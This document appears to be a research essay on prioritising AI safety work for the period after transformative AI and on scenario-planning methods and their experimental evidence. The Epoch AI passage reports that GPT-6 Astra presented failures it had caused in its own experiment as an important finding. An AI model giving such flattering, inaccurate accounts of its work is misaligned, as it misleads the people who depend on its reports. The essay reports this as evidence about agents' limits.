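The same reasoning suggests how a whole field might divide its effort. If work has *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of the work on a problem adds the same benefit, then an extra hour is worth half as much on a problem that has already had twice as many hours. The best division makes an extra hour worth the same on every problem, which happens when the effort on each problem is proportional to the value that early work on it keeps.

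If three equally important problems have a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of timely AI help, early work on them keeps 0.109, 0.505 and 0.901 of its value. Dividing effort in proportion to these figures gives the problems about 7, 33 and 60 per cent of the total. The 7 per cent for the problem that AI will very probably solve is still considerably more than the low-effort first answer that the memo recommends for some questions would take.

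One of the memo's writers replied that the mathematics was right but that treating the matter as a discount could mislead. Anyone who works on a later problem in case AI help doesn't arrive should plan for a world without that help. In that world, one company may have raced ahead without doing the work, or AI may have remained bad at the kind of thinking the problem required. A proposal that relied on every government having excellent AI advisers would be useless there.

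The value of early work also depends on *leverage*, meaning how much difference people's work could make in a world without timely help. The writer expected such worlds to go significantly worse, but was unsure whether early work would affect them more or less than other worlds. With a 90 per cent chance of help, the simple calculation leaves early work with a ninth of its value. If early work has five times as much effect in worlds without help as that calculation assumes, it keeps about half its value. If it has a fifth as much effect, it keeps about 3 per cent. Neither person estimated this factor.

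The writer suggested that the most valuable work might be to make timely help more likely. Another reader went further and wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, or just try very hard to make the handover of strategy to AI go well. The same reader saw value in doing some of the postponed research anyway, because people who have tried to answer a question know what a good answer looks like, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you can do yourself.

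The two main participants disagreed most about how high *p* can reasonably go. The writer thought some tasks would become so easy after an intelligence explosion that *p* could safely be set above 90 per cent. The writer suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would become much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The commenter thought 90 per cent was hard to exceed, because outsiders may have no access to the best systems, ideas may need years to spread before anyone can act on them, and AI's engineering skills may improve well before its philosophical ones.

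The moon analogy is weaker than it looks because about two centuries passed between the start of the industrial revolution and the first landing. If AI compresses the same amount of change into a few years, the new capacity for thought and the problem it is supposed to solve might arrive at almost the same time. This disagreement matters a lot because raising the chance of help from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the value of early work by more than a factor of five.

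### Will AI help come in time?

AI already does a lot of the work in AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

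OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. Its main figures appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

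These figures come from AI research, where agents can often check their work by running a program. The memo depends on help with strategy, which offers few such tests. Even within OpenAI's work, success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The September report also said that high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output, and that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

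The gains so far are also much smaller than a hundredfold. Asked hypothetically in a survey, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth about ten without them, a multiplier of roughly 1.7.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave participants eight working hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Reaching a factor of a hundred would take about eight successive improvements of that size. At the present pace of new models, that could happen within the memo's range of one and a half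 to fifteen years, but only if the improvements carried over from optimising programs to thinking about strategy.

The research group Epoch AI ran a better test of research judgement. It asked leading models to do some of its own work, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements in October. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that involved judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

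Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes. Epoch AI did drop one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. In November Epoch AI tested six models, including newer versions of the October leaders. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

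Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tried a harder test with two unpublished AI papers. They gave agents each paper's main research question, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. When automated reviewers criticised their work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for AI models unspent.

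Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. The agents' failures could also be due as much to the software that organised their work as to the models. Still, Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues report a similar weakness, poor judgement in open-ended work, and strategy research is nearly all open-ended.

One reason this weakness could last is *Amdahl's law*, the principle that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the present work a hundred times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed. The work then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/100 of the original time, so research goes about twice as fast if AI takes over half the work and about nine times as fast if it takes over 90 per cent. Even if AI did 99 per cent of the work instantly, the remaining 1 per cent would limit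 the increase to a hundredfold. The memo's threshold therefore requires AI to take over practically everything in strategic research, including the judgement that it now does worst.

People may also find it hard to tell when they have reached the threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. Progress in strategy would be even harder to measure, because researchers have no agreed way to score an answer about how to govern a society that doesn't yet exist.

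### What if explosive progress never comes?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the test with the two unpublished papers, doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. They think AI can speed up narrow tasks with checkable results, but that this will not lead to explosive progress in general. Even if agents learned to do open-ended research, other obstacles could slow them down, such as a shortage of computing power or the need to collect data from real-world experiments. Some obstacles may still be unknown because no one has reached them yet. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for their position on superintelligence, and they recruited some collaborators who did not share it.

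Someone confident in this view could conclude that planning for superintelligence is misdirected, and that safety researchers should concentrate on AI that people use as an ordinary technology. The research tilt toward near-term scenarios would then be too small, if anything. But the same doubts count against the argument for deferring later problems, which relies on AI multiplying research capacity. If it doesn't, people will have to answer any later questions themselves, although they may have decades to do it.

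The simple formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the problem will arise. A problem with a one in five chance of arising deserves a fifth of the weight it would get if it were certain, whether or not AI could help with it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, an account of a July 2025 workshop held by the policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagreed about the chance of highly automated AI research, but warns that increasing automation could cause "major strategic surprise". This kind of uncertainty is a reason to prepare on a modest scale rather than do nothing.

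### Sorting the later problems

The table combines the memo's advice with MacAskill and Moorhouse's deadlines. In most cases, part of a problem can wait and another part can't.

| Later problem | Part that can probably wait | Part that needs work now |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning superintelligence | Detailed plans for systems far beyond present ones | Making early systems reliable enough to help |
| Seizure of power | Defences against coups that would need very strong AI | Checks on people who could use weaker AI to take over |
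| Resources in space | Dividing up other stars and galaxies | Proposals for the next agreements, and perhaps a temporary ban on probes leaving the Solar System |
| Digital minds | Detailed rules for their care | Avoiding bad norms that would be hard to reverse |
| Superintelligent legal agents | A complete legal system | Liability and identification rules for present agents |
| Nanotechnology | Most preparation | Keeping a few experts informed |

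The two sides disagree most about space. The memo predicts that the important decisions will come after people have much better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the first country or company to exploit resources in space could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, and that settled star systems may be easy to defend. Their proposed ban on interstellar probes is a sensible compromise because it is meant to delay the decision until that advice exists. Someone would still have to persuade governments to adopt the ban before anyone could launch a probe.

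Digital minds present a similar choice. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and detailed rules written now would probably fit future systems badly. The most obvious rule for political rights, one vote for each copy of an AI, would give power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. But companies are already deciding what their models should say about having feelings, and have a commercial interest in models that deny having any. One reader of the memo thought the best reason to work on AI welfare today was to keep these early practices from becoming permanent.

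The arithmetic also gives a rough way to judge the overall tilt toward early problems. If early-period and later-period problems are equally important as groups, and AI will not help with the early ones, the later ones should get about a third of the effort if the chance of timely AI help with them is 50 per cent, and about a tenth if it is 90 per cent. On the stricter definitions, later-period problems account for 2 to 8 per cent of the technical outputs in Arb Research's review. To justify that share, researchers would have to be about 92 to 99 per cent sure that AI help will come in time.

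Few people could defend that much confidence, given how poorly present agents handle open-ended research. However, the comparison is crude, because it counts outputs instead of effort and leaves out policy research, where much of the work on later problems takes place. Early problems might also matter more, since an early catastrophe would prevent people from dealing with any others. If the early group matters three times as much, the best share for the later group falls to about 14 per cent with a 50 per cent chance of help, and to about 3.5 per cent with a 90 per cent chance.

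The tilt toward near-term scenarios is easier to criticise on particular problems than in general. Both sides want work now on part of gradual disempowerment, although it sounds like a problem for the later period. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the gradual transfer of social functions to AI among the competitive pressures that people may be able to influence only before superintelligence arrives. The memo argues that society must predict which of its checks and balances will stop working once AI has a large role in the economy, and repair them in advance. Arb Research estimates that only five to ten people do technical work on the research agenda closest to this problem.

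## How do scenario planning, wargames and similar methods work?

Anyone choosing which later problems to work on has to guess at unknowns, such as whether AI help will come in time. Katzke, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that forecasting has a poor record on such questions. Forecasters usually begin with how often similar events have happened, but there have been no transitions to transformative AI. In one tournament on existential risks, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated for months and still disagreed about AI. In a contest on AI progress, the forecasts narrowly beat chance, although an analysis of other AI questions was more favourable.

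Scenario planning and related methods let people prepare without first predicting what will happen. All of them start from an imagined situation, but they are meant to improve different things.

| Method | What it should improve | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Two-axis scenarios | Range of futures considered, and choice of plans that work in several | Planners change or drop a plan after testing it |
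| Table of parameters | Range, including unfamiliar combinations | A combination nobody had considered turns out to be plausible and to matter |
| Year-by-year narrative | Understanding of how one event leads to another | The writer finds a missing or implausible step |
| Backcasting | Attention to distant goals | The plan gains an early step that nobody had intended to take |
| Premortem | Willingness to admit a plan's weaknesses | The team fixes one before starting |
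| Tabletop exercise | Speed and coordination of response | Participants find a gap in their procedures and close it |
| Wargame | Understanding of other parties | Players meet a reaction they had not foreseen and adjust their plans |

These exercises can be useful even if the imagined events never happen. If people find a locked emergency exit during a fire drill, the drill was worth holding even if the building never burns down.

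### Four scenarios from two uncertainties

The best-known way to build scenarios is to cross two uncertainties. According to *Methods for Building Scenarios*, Pierre Wack drew an early grid of this kind at Shell's French company, with the supply of natural gas on one axis and the future of France's oil rules on the other. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes a version that takes at least eight people and about half a day, plus a shorter session to test plans:

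1. List the forces that could change the subject, and place each on a grid according to how important and how uncertain it is. Important and fairly certain changes call for action now. The important and uncertain ones go into the scenarios.
2. Express each of these as a range between two extreme but plausible outcomes. Choose two ranges that matter a great deal and are independent of each other.
3. Cross them to get four combinations, and describe work, education, politics and daily life in each. Everyone contributes to all four.
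4. Name the scenarios without revealing which one the group prefers.
5. Give each scenario to a separate group, which decides whether each plan would work there, need changes or be redundant. The group may not alter the scenario to rescue a plan.

Independence matters because two uncertainties that rise and fall together produce only two believable scenarios out of four.

Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, explain two other conventions. Scenario builders look for plausible futures, whether or not they are probable. They also leave their own organisation out of the stories and include only events it can't control, so that the organisation can test its choices against each story.

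### A worked example

Suppose a foundation can fund one research programme on the world after transformative AI. Its staff choose two uncertainties. The first is whether most people, or only governments and large companies, have a capable AI adviser that is loyal to them. The dispute over gradual disempowerment depends largely on this. The second is whether AI becomes good at open-ended judgement or remains much better at tasks with checkable results. The two can vary independently, since a company could sell poor advisers to everyone or keep excellent ones for itself.

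The staff name the four scenarios after buildings:

- In *Town Hall*, access is wide and judgement is good. People send their AI advisers to negotiate taxes and rents, and few read the agreements.
- In *Palace*, access is narrow and judgement is good. Ministers and company boards get excellent advice, while everyone else lives on state payments and can't tell whether the terms are fair.
- In *Market*, access is wide and judgement is poor. Everyone has a tireless assistant, and public life is full of confident bad advice.
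- In *Factory*, access is narrow and judgement is poor. A few owners run automated industry very efficiently, with no better idea than today's leaders of what it should be for.

The foundation could fund draft laws that give every citizen a right to a loyal AI adviser. It could fund tests of AI advice on questions that have no checkable answer. Or it could fund measures of how far governments and companies still respond to people, with agreed steps to take if the measures fall. The staff score the good each programme would do from 0 to 10. These scores are guesses for illustration.

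| Programme | Town Hall | Palace | Market | Factory | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to an adviser | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tests of advice | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Measures of influence | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If the staff consider Palace the most likely scenario and plan only for that, they will fund the right to an adviser. That right does little in the other three scenarios, because people in Town Hall and Market already have advisers and the advisers in Factory aren't much good. The measures of influence are the robust choice because they are useful in all four scenarios, though they are not the best choice in any of them.

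Even the most likely of four scenarios may be unlikely. If the staff give Palace a 40 per cent chance and each of the others 20 per cent, the right to an adviser scores 4.4 on average, the tests 4.6 and the measures 5.2. If the other three scenarios remain equally likely, the right to an adviser outscores the measures only when the chance of Palace exceeds about 53 per cent. The staff can now ask forecasters the narrower question of whether Palace is more likely than that. Katzke recommends combining the methods in this way because few strategies work in every scenario, so someone has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

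The result depends on the accuracy of the scores. If the staff have overrated the measures by two points in every scenario, that programme has the worst average of the three. Wright and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of giving each option a few ticks or crosses, because it ignores trade-offs between different aims. A single number from 0 to 10 has the same fault, since it can't show, for example, that a programme would protect people's influence but delay new medicines.

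Another weakness of the two-axis method is that it tends to produce "useful caricatures of the present" more than radically imaginative futures, as Libarynth's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* warns. This matters particularly for the later period. Town halls, palaces, markets and factories already exist. The foundation's staff have changed who has AI and how good it is, but kept taxes, rents, ministers and company boards.

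### Building scenarios from a table of parameters

Planners might imagine less familiar futures if they considered a larger set of uncertainties. Katzke proposes starting with "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which policies would work, such as when transformative AI arrives, how quickly it then improves and how hard it is to align. The planner lists the possible values of each parameter and combines one value of each into a scenario. The planner then discards combinations that make no sense and tests strategies in the rest.

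One of Katzke's examples combines two parameters, the date of AGI (in about five years, in about twenty, or not in the foreseeable future) and the difficulty of technical safety (three levels), to produce nine scenarios. Which value of one parameter is better can depend on the other. Someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, AGI in five years could be better because people would get the benefits sooner.

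The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law, which Katzke reviews, has 486. They assessed most of the parameters separately, which made the work manageable but missed most effects of combining them. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters with a total of 47 possible values, enough for 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers, which became their scenarios. As Katzke points out, those scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do, and doubts about expert forecasts were a main reason for using scenarios.

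Checking pairs of values makes large tables more manageable. Forty-seven values form at most 1,081 pairs, and each impossible pair eliminates every scenario that contains it. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the UK government used such checks to build its AI scenarios. In 2023 its team chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. The team reduced these to 13 by comparing the outcomes with one another, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 update has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, and again five scenarios. The scenarios leave out UK government action so that officials can test policies against them.

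These scenarios describe 2030, with only brief notes about developments towards 2040. Convergence Analysis' research agenda, *AI Clarity*, also started near the present, giving priority to scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years because society would have little time to prepare. Katzke adds that methods for narrower subjects, such as short timelines, are simpler and so probably better for early research. Even if transformative AI arrives soon, researchers could study the long period after it, but neither project made that period its main subject. The method doesn't determine how far ahead its users look, since a table of parameters works equally well for 2030 and 2060.

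### Writing the future one year at a time

A grid or table describes where the world might end up but can leave out how it gets there. For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in the same way. He wanted the most realistic detailed history he could manage. In an interview for Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he explained that he had guessed a plausible continuation for each year without being confident of every detail.

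The work is useful because a writer can't skip steps. To get from the present to Palace, the foundation's staff would have to decide when cheap, loyal AI advisers disappeared, who withdrew them and why voters allowed it. If they can't find a believable answer, they have some reason to doubt that Palace is plausible.

But a wrong guess about one year affects all the years after it. Wright and colleagues also warn that people who build a story from a chain of events tend to become more confident in it than the odds of the separate events justify. Writing several different stories can help, but this method usually produces one.

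Writing a scenario that runs from the present to the later period also takes a lot of work. Kokotajlo found the 2021 piece hard to write because he had to invent many details and keep them realistic. He had meant to continue to the singularity or beyond, but published only as far as 2026. He later wrote that he had "chickened out", in a passage quoted in the announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* was his second attempt, and this time he had a team, which drew on trends, wargames and expert comments.

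### Working backwards from a desired future

*Backcasting* begins with the future that people want. GO-Science recommends it for overcoming "present bias", the preference for immediate gains over distant ones, so it comes closer than the other methods to addressing the suspected bias in AI safety research toward near-term scenarios.

The group lists the differences between the desired future and the present. It then works backward from that future to today, identifying what would have to happen at each step. It marks the essential events and rates each as wholly, partly or not at all within its control. For events it can influence, it lists the obstacles and first steps. For the rest, it works out who controls them and how to persuade those people. The result is a dated plan.

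Suppose the foundation wants Town Hall. People would be unwise to let AI advisers negotiate for them unless courts could punish companies for selling disloyal ones. Courts would need an accepted test of loyalty, and to design that test, someone would first have to define a conflict of interest for an AI adviser. A lawyer could start on that definition this year.

Katzke makes a similar case for "theories of victory", which are accounts of how humanity avoids existential catastrophe. It is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. Katzke adds that the victory should last. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century is about 63 per cent. A plan that gets people safely through the arrival of transformative AI could still fail later.

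The memo *Which questions can't we punt?* doubts that anyone can reason reliably backwards through several eras of upheaval. The Town Hall plan would be useless if courts no longer had any power over AI companies. A quick GO-Science exercise might expose such problems. For half an hour, one group works forwards from the present while another works backwards from the desired future, without seeing each other's timelines. Differences between the timelines show where the plan needs more thought.

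### The premortem

In a *premortem*, people assume that their plan has failed and explain why. Klein (2007) describes the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, including ones they would normally be too tactful to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. Afterwards, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

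The announcement makes criticism part of the task. In one of Klein's cases, a team was developing software to help the military plan air campaigns. A member who had kept quiet throughout a long opening meeting said in the premortem that the program would take hours to run on some of the laptops in use. The developers already had a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. Wright and colleagues note that basic scenario workshops don't protect junior people in this way when they don't want to contradict their managers.

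A premortem for a project about the later period could take researchers less than an afternoon. The foundation's staff might imagine that it is 2040 and their measures of influence have failed. Perhaps companies stopped sharing the data, or the measures fell and nobody had the authority to act. The staff could address both problems before spending any money. Klein's article cites only one study supporting the method, and Jason Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on it thin.

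### Tabletop exercises and wargames

Unlike the methods above, in which participants face no opposition, a tabletop exercise puts them under some pressure by making them respond to an emergency. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, written for emergency planners in the United States, sets out the basic form, in which a facilitator describes the emergency and the group discusses a list of problems. In a more advanced form, scripted messages change the situation as the exercise goes on. Participants refer to their real plans and legal powers, so they may discover that two agencies each expected the other to act. The *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends reviewing immediately afterwards whether the exercise met its aims, what went well and what gaps it exposed.

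In a wargame, the players' decisions determine what happens next. NATO's definition includes players who make decisions, friction that interferes with their plans, and feedback on the results. Suppose the foundation wants to test its measures of influence in Palace. One team plays the government, another an AI company and a third an association of citizens. The company offers to run the tax office at half the cost if the government stops publishing some of the figures the measures rely on. Each team chooses its response in private. An umpire works out the consequences from the rules and data, perhaps with a roll of the dice, and the next turn starts from there. Over several turns, the foundation might learn that the company had an easier way to defeat the measures than anyone had expected.

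The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) values opponents who think and adapt, because they expose weaknesses that a plan's supporters would miss. It also lists the method's limits. Nobody can repeat a wargame exactly, because different players make different choices. A game can show that an event is plausible but not that it is probable. Uninformed or overconfident players may do more harm than good, and designers can spoil a game by steering it towards the answer they expect. For these reasons, the handbook favours many small, cheap games over a single large one.

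Wargames set after transformative AI are also limited because nobody can play a character much more intelligent than themselves, a problem that troubled Vinge as a novelist. An umpire could let the AI team move several times for each human turn or see the other teams' plans. That would roughly imitate a human-like mind running very fast, but it would not give the players ideas that no human could have. These games are therefore probably more useful for studying how people and institutions react to AI than for discovering what a superintelligence would do.

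### Could AI write the scenarios?

These methods take up busy people's time, and AI could do much of the work. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* suggests "scenario planning on tap", a tool that would produce coherent stories about possible futures on request and let users explore the effects of different choices.

A commenter with experience of scenario planning objected that its main value often comes from having the relevant people think about the future together for a while, and that people may never read the finished scenarios. If a machine did the work, decision-makers could lose the skill of exploring possible futures and might feel more distant from future generations. The range of options could also narrow, because the machine would lack the participants' unwritten knowledge. GO-Science also attributes the effects of such projects to involving decision-makers throughout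 rather than handing them a final report, though it admits that these effects are hard to prove afterwards.

The objection rests on professional experience rather than a controlled comparison. If it is right, safety researchers will gain much less from reading vivid scenarios about the later period than from writing their own. Cunningham's experience of reading about such a world without absorbing the arguments also suggests this. The commenter didn't consider any of these problems fatal, and they matter less for the more mechanical parts of the work, such as checking a thousand pairs of values for contradictions.

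## Do these methods improve judgement in experiments?

Few people have run controlled tests of scenario planning. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) put the number of distinct ways to build scenarios at twenty-three and note that researchers have tested few of them. One reason is that many people in the field distrust experiments. A real project happens in a particular organisation, and its benefits may depend on the whole sequence of steps and on who takes part, which a laboratory can't reproduce. Derbyshire and colleagues take this objection seriously but still think it is worth testing single parts of the process.

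Some existing experiments compare forecasts with what happened, while others record how confident people feel or what they choose. None seems to measure which problems researchers would choose to work on, so they provide only indirect evidence about the tilt toward near-term scenarios in AI safety research.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised experiment that one group ran as part of its entry. In the first year, the group randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive no training, scenario training or probability training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. The group also randomly assigned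 the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25.

Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence.

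The volunteers then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012, and could change their forecasts until a question closed. Mellers and colleagues graded them with *Brier scores*, which add up the squared differences between a forecast and the outcome. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. If someone gives an event a 90 per cent chance and it happens, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Anyone who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

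Overall, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were larger than chance would easily explain. The table gives average first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
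| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
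| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped mainly at the start. Averaged across the three ways of working, it improved scores by 0.04 in the first week and by less than 0.01 in the later periods. Probability training improved them by at least 0.04 throughout. The first-week result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use scenarios for the distant future, because forecasters know least about a question in its first week. But the gain is small compared with the 0.13 improvement that untrained people working alone made between the first week and the last, as news came in and the deadline approached.

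After the first week, working in a team helped much more than scenario training. This partly supports the view that the value of scenario planning comes from people thinking together, though the teams also had extra training in sharing evidence and criticising each other's reasoning.

The ranking of the two kinds of training is less certain than it appears. Among people who forecast alone and attempted more than 30 questions, both kinds improved accuracy by about a tenth. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training as a separate condition in the second year, so the evidence for it comes from a single year. The experiment also can't show which part of scenario training worked. People may have benefited from imagining more futures, or from the warnings about what can go wrong when they do.

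Training can also make people do worse when something surprising happens. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011.

The best forecasters began at roughly 20 per cent, about the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

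### When imagining more futures makes people less accurate

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped design the tournament experiment, had already found that scenario exercises can lead people to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked political experts to imagine various ways that Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about this part of the book, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

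The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. That caution is reasonable, since Canada and Japan each had only one actual future to compare with the forecasts. The total of 158 per cent is stronger evidence of harm because it would be wrong whatever had happened to Canada.

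Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but the scenario exercises misled them more. According to LeCompte, the effect was larger for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. AI safety researchers who imagine the world after transformative AI are experts imagining enormous change, so if Tetlock's results carry over, the open-minded ones would be especially likely to overrate whatever the exercise described.

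The underlying mistake is related to the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Suppose Quebec has a 10 per cent chance of seceding within ten years. If it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that the rest of Canada fragments, and if that happens too, there is a 20 per cent chance that Alberta joins the United States. The chance of both secession and fragmentation is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 per cent. The chance of all three events is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.6 per cent.

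Each added detail makes the story less probable because it rules out futures in which that detail is wrong. But details also supply causes and images, which make the story easier to follow and believe. Someone who has just read about angry Albertans and a referendum might give the full story a 5 per cent chance, more than the 3 per cent chance of its first two steps, even though the story can't come true without them.

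Imagining several stories can cause a similar error even if each estimate looks modest. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 3 per cent chance of breaking up, then imagines four incompatible ways it could happen and gives each a 2 per cent chance. Those estimates add up to 8 per cent, though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Tetlock thinks this happens because vivid stories make it "increasingly taxing" to keep the other possibilities in mind.

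LeCompte reports that thinking about how past events might have turned out differently did help experts remember their own earlier forecasts more accurately. People usually remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. But imagining alternative histories again led experts to give probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent, and foxes again made the larger error.

### Do several scenarios make people less overconfident?

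Planners often recommend considering several scenarios to reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker, a management researcher, suggested in 1993 that scenarios might work by countering one bias with another. A detailed story makes an unusual future seem more likely than it is, which could help someone who was too sure that the future would be ordinary.

Two of his four experiments tested whether scenarios affected people's confidence. Business students estimated quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less sure. This summary comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, who point out that the experiments had no control group.

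Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. They had 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast how a quantity such as world population or Chicago's murder rate would change over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

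Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only the second experiment had a control group, or because the business students knew more about their topics. The two experiments also measured different things. A story can make people more confident in their best guess by helping them understand the topic, even if they give a wider range around that guess. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence from uncertainty, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty.

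Neither experiment showed whether scenarios made forecasts more accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this with 68 business students at a Turkish university. The students saw graphs of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets and predicted the next week's demand. Goodwin and colleagues randomly gave some students only the graphs, and gave others the graphs with a best-case and a worst-case scenario, both worded either mildly or strongly.

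The graphs showed random variation around 125 units, so 125 was the ideal forecast every time. Students without scenarios missed it by an average of 16.9 units. Those with mild scenarios missed it by 24.3 and those with strong scenarios by 23.4, about 40 per cent more than students without scenarios. A standard forecasting program missed it by 10.7.

The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph. If demand had just been high, they gave more weight to the optimistic scenario and discounted the other one. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. In all three groups, nearly everyone greatly underestimated how much demand could vary.

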